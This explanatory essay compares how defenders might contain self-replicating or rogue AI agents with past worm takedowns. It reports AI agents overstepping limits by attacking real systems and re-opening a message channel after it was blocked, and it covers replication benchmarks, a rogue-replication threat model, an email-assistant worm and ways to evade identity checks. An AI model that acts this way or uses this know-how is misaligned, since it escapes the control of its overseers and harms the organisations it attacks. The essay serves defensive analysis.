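In the third, the agent runs from copied weights on computers that it or its operator controls. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Many developers publish their models' weights, so an attacker doesn't need to steal them. In 2025, researchers at New York University built PromptLock, an experimental piece of ransomware that used a model with published weights. Journalists called it the first AI-powered ransomware, but Marcus Hutchins's article *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) points out that nobody ever used it in a real attack.

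The table shows who could cut each dependency without knowing who is behind the agent.

| Dependency | Malware that calls a hosted model | Agent inside a developer's systems | Model running from copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The provider, by revoking keys or refusing the requests | The developer, by stopping the run | Nobody |
| Computing power | The provider, for the model; the malware itself needs little | The developer | Cloud companies for rented machines; owners for hijacked ones |
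| Money | The provider, if it cancels unpaid or stolen accounts | Not needed, because the developer pays | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Accounts elsewhere | The services that host them | The services that host them | The services that host them |
| Network | The victim's network operator, by blocking the provider's address | The developer for outgoing traffic; victims for their own systems | Hosting and internet companies, once they find the machines |

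A provider has to be able to tell the agent's requests from legitimate ones. This is hard, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it used a downloadable model on its own computers instead. The same safeguards would presumably have stopped some attackers, but a provider can also mistakenly cut off defenders who depend on it.

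Cutting off model access works best against malware already in circulation that has one provider's address and keys written into it. But its author can build the next version around another provider or a downloaded model. If the malware can choose among several providers while running, all of them have to refuse it, just as more than one hundred registries had to block Conficker C's domains.

### How well can models copy themselves?

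The third arrangement would be the hardest to stop, but it requires a model that can obtain computers, move its weights to them and keep running. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided this into separate abilities. The paper's 20 groups of tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of weights, installing a model on a new machine and keeping it there.

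The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. With the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine. The measure is generous. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

This reaches 50% when p is only 6.7%. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves, though they were improving quickly. It later reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

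An agent's success rate for the whole process of copying itself can be much lower than its rate for each separate task. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has to complete five steps in a row and manages each 60% of the time. It finishes all five in 0.6^5, or about 8%, of attempts. The population can still grow if the agent can keep trying after it fails. A copy that can try 20 times before defenders remove it produces 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 new copies on average, so the population grows. If defenders remove it after ten attempts, it produces 0.8 on average and the population dies out, so defenders may not need to stop every copy.

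Researchers at Fudan University had reported higher success rates in December 2024. One downloadable model made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and another did so in nine of ten. However, both models started with access to their own files and copied themselves on the same machine, so they did not have to break into or pay for another computer.

A self-spreading agent also faces the difficulty of breaking into other computers. Hutchins cites a 2026 test in which the UK institute had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Hutchins estimates that each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success, whereas a conventional worm can try another computer for free.

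He takes this as evidence that attackers would do better to hire people. But success in the test was still rising when the model reached its spending limit, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face a few months later got through a real company's defences. Hundreds of those agents shared what they found, an advantage that a single model in a test lacks. The July incidents therefore weaken his argument from the model's failures. They provide less evidence about replication, because OpenAI started the agents and supplied their computing power. Anthropic likewise states that its models did not copy themselves out of its systems.

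An AI worm can consist of text alone, without containing a model. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one that spread through AI email assistants. Reading a message that contained the text made an assistant copy it into further messages, which then affected other assistants. Such a worm depends on the assistants it passes through, so their operators could filter out the repeated text without knowing who wrote the first message.

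### Planning for a model that nobody hosts

METR had considered the third arrangement in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. In this scenario, agents get hold of model weights, earn money through fraud or other work, and buy computing power to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier that would keep the number of agents small once models were capable enough. It also thought agents could spread across many hidden groups of computers, which the authorities would struggle to find.

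This analysis concerned possible future models, and later evidence supports parts of it. The July agents stored files with outside services and kept using credentials they found, which a replicating agent would also have to do. But they did not pay for their own computing power, and the size of the population in the scenario depends on agents doing so. To pay for it, an agent would have to keep earning more than its copies cost to run while banks and cloud companies closed accounts that looked fraudulent.

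A year later, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American policy research organisation RAND, considered what governments could do if such an AI had already spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. It examined three extreme measures: destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and all risked enormous collateral damage.

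All three measures work without knowing who is responsible. An electromagnetic pulse, for example, destroys electronics regardless of who started the AI. But that alone doesn't make them practical. Shutting down the internet would hurt everybody, unlike blocking Conficker's unregistered domain names, which hurt almost nobody. It might not even stop the agents, because a model that has its weights and electricity can keep running offline.

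There are many targeted options between blocking a domain name and shutting down the internet. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and the models in RepliBench had trouble passing such checks. They could also suspend machines that attack others. Neither step requires a theory about who is behind the agent. However, an agent could pass the identity check by hiring a person or stealing a customer's account.

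A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, makes the broader case for defending the targets. If defenders could stop a harmful AI when it tries to do damage, the defence would work whether the AI had escaped its developer, a hostile state controlled it or anyone could download it. Stopping it in time is hard, though. Hugging Face closed its systems to an attacker it could not identify, but only after the agents had reached its internal data. Keeping much more capable agents out of every important target is a far larger task.

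### A fixed list and a program that chooses

Defenders could register Conficker's domain names in advance because the worm's formula always gave the same names for a given date. An AI agent can read an error message, notice that a service has closed its account, and look for another service, so nobody can compute a list of everything it might try.

After the Working Group's announcement, Conficker's author took four days to release one new version and three weeks to release variant C. The agents at OpenAI were quicker. The company finished restricting their improvised message channel on 6 July and resumed its tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had set up another. This is only one case, and nobody was watching for a new channel, so it doesn't show how quickly agents would adapt to defenders who were watching for one.

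The effect of faster adaptation depends on how fast the defenders are. Suppose an agent uses one channel at a time. Defenders take D days to find and close each new channel, and the agent takes A days to open the next one. The share of time for which it is cut off is:

A ÷ (A + D)

| Time to open a new channel | Time to close it | Share of time cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 2 days | 91% |
| 2 days | 2 days | 50% |
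| 1 hour | 2 days | 2% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |

The first row uses the three weeks that Conficker C took, and the other numbers are invented. Against an agent that needs an hour, volunteers who check lists at night would achieve almost nothing. An agent that opened several channels in advance would be even harder to stop, because defenders would have to close all of them at once.

However, freely choosing a channel makes it harder for the agents to find one another. If a thousand copies lose contact and each picks a new meeting place at random, neither defenders nor the other copies can predict its choice. The copies need a shared rule to meet again, and a defender who captures one copy can study that rule. If the rule used the day's news instead of the date, defenders couldn't work out the meeting place in advance, but they could still do so once the news was out. OpenAI's agents found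 one another because they all used the same internal service, and on 20 July the company disabled 311 storage areas on it that the agents had used for messages.

The more serious weakness of the analogy is that an agent may not need to stay in contact with anyone. Computers infected with Conficker could get no new instructions once they lost contact with its author, but an agent that runs from copied weights can write its own. Closing its command channel would stop its author from steering it and stop its copies from sharing discoveries the way the agents at OpenAI did, but each copy would carry on alone. Defenders would have to cut off what the copies need to keep running, above all computing power.

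The analogy with WannaCry's kill switch is weaker still. Hutchins could learn what the worm did from two test runs, but a language model can respond differently to the same situation. In Anthropic's three incidents, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the systems were real. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few uncontrolled cases, and a defender couldn't rely on an agent stopping as the third model did.

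Defenders might still be able to make an agent stop. In 2024 Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built decoy services that answer an attacking agent with text designed to mislead its model, and reported that this disrupted more than 95% of attacks in their tests. Defenders don't need to know who sent the agent to use this method, but developers train models to ignore such text, so the effect measured on 2024 models may not last.

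### The size of a large model

The best argument for the defenders is that language models are far larger than worms. WannaCry's program was about 4 megabytes and ran on almost any Windows computer. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The table shows how long files of these sizes would take to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

| Program | Size | Time to copy |
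|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 4 megabytes | 0.3 seconds |
| Model with 20 billion weights, half a byte each | 10 gigabytes | 13 minutes |
| Model with 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 gigabytes | 3 hours |
| Model with a trillion weights, one byte each | 1,000 gigabytes | 22 hours |

The computer also has to hold the model in memory. Many office computers have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory, so the smallest of these models might just fit but would run slowly. The largest would need 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few of the millions of machines that Conficker infected could have run anything like it, and their owners would have noticed a program that used all their memory.

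Computers that can run large models are concentrated in data centres, whose operators are easier to contact than millions of home users. The defence would therefore be more like the one against Srizbi's hosting company than the one against Conficker. But data centres also have much faster connections, and at 10 gigabits a second even the largest model in the table takes only 13 minutes to copy. Stolen computing power can also go unnoticed for a while. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, and some owners find out only when they see the bill.

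An attacker can also avoid the problem by having a small worm on each infected computer send its questions to one large model on a rented server. The worm could then spread as fast as WannaCry, but every copy would depend on that server, so defenders would again need to find and close a command server. Running a smaller model on each infected computer would avoid this dependency, but each copy would presumably be less able to adapt. Developers keep making small models more capable, so this trade-off may not last.

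### Is "machine speed" new?

Hutchins's September 2026 article criticizes security companies that claim AI now lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He responds that attacks were automatic decades before language models. In 2003, the number of computers infected with the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. He writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

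The Hugging Face attack supports his point about speed. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours, or fewer than three a minute for the whole swarm. That is much faster than a human intruder working alone, but extremely slow for a worm. The agents were dangerous because they could find a way through one particular company's defences, which Slammer could not do.

Hutchins recommends that companies give each account only the access it needs, prevent most office computers from connecting directly to one another, and automatically isolate any machine that shows clear signs of password theft. These are ordinary precautions that work against any attacker. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first computer, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. A company that needs a meeting before it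 disconnects a machine will be too slow in either case, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with these recommendations but objects that Hutchins uses his evidence selectively. He accepts CrowdStrike's times as solid and plays down its finding that attacks by groups using AI rose by 89%, although both figures come from the same company's customers and the same press release. The criticism is fair, but it leaves his practical advice intact. A precaution such as storing passwords where an intruder can't read them works at any speed.

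He seems too confident in dismissing AI for defense. Hugging Face says that a language model helped it notice the attack, and that AI analysis of the log took hours instead of days. The company is hardly neutral about the usefulness of AI, but if the claim is even roughly right, AI would save time for defenders who have to understand 17,000 actions before they know which credentials to revoke.

### When defenders need to know the source

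*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack. They wanted to know quickly who was responsible, because they favoured incompatible responses to China, terrorists and an AI acting without human control. According to RAND's full report, they learned about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack.

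This is a good objection to postponing attribution, at least for governments, because retaliating against China for an attack that no person had ordered could start a war. But the participants also asked for better protection of critical infrastructure and a response plan prepared in advance, and both would help against any of the suspects.

The July attack adds a technical reason to look for the source early. Learning that the agents were OpenAI's let OpenAI shut them down, whereas knowing who wrote Conficker would not have switched off any infected computers. For this, Hugging Face needed to know only whose computers were running the model, not why the agents had attacked or who was to blame.

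Defenders could ask every large AI developer that narrower question at once, without accusing anyone. When Anthropic searched its own records in July, it found all three incidents by the next day. A similar request on 16 July might have exposed OpenAI's agents a few days sooner. But if an agent were running from copied weights on rented machines, no developer's records would show it, and the companies renting out the machines would have to search instead.
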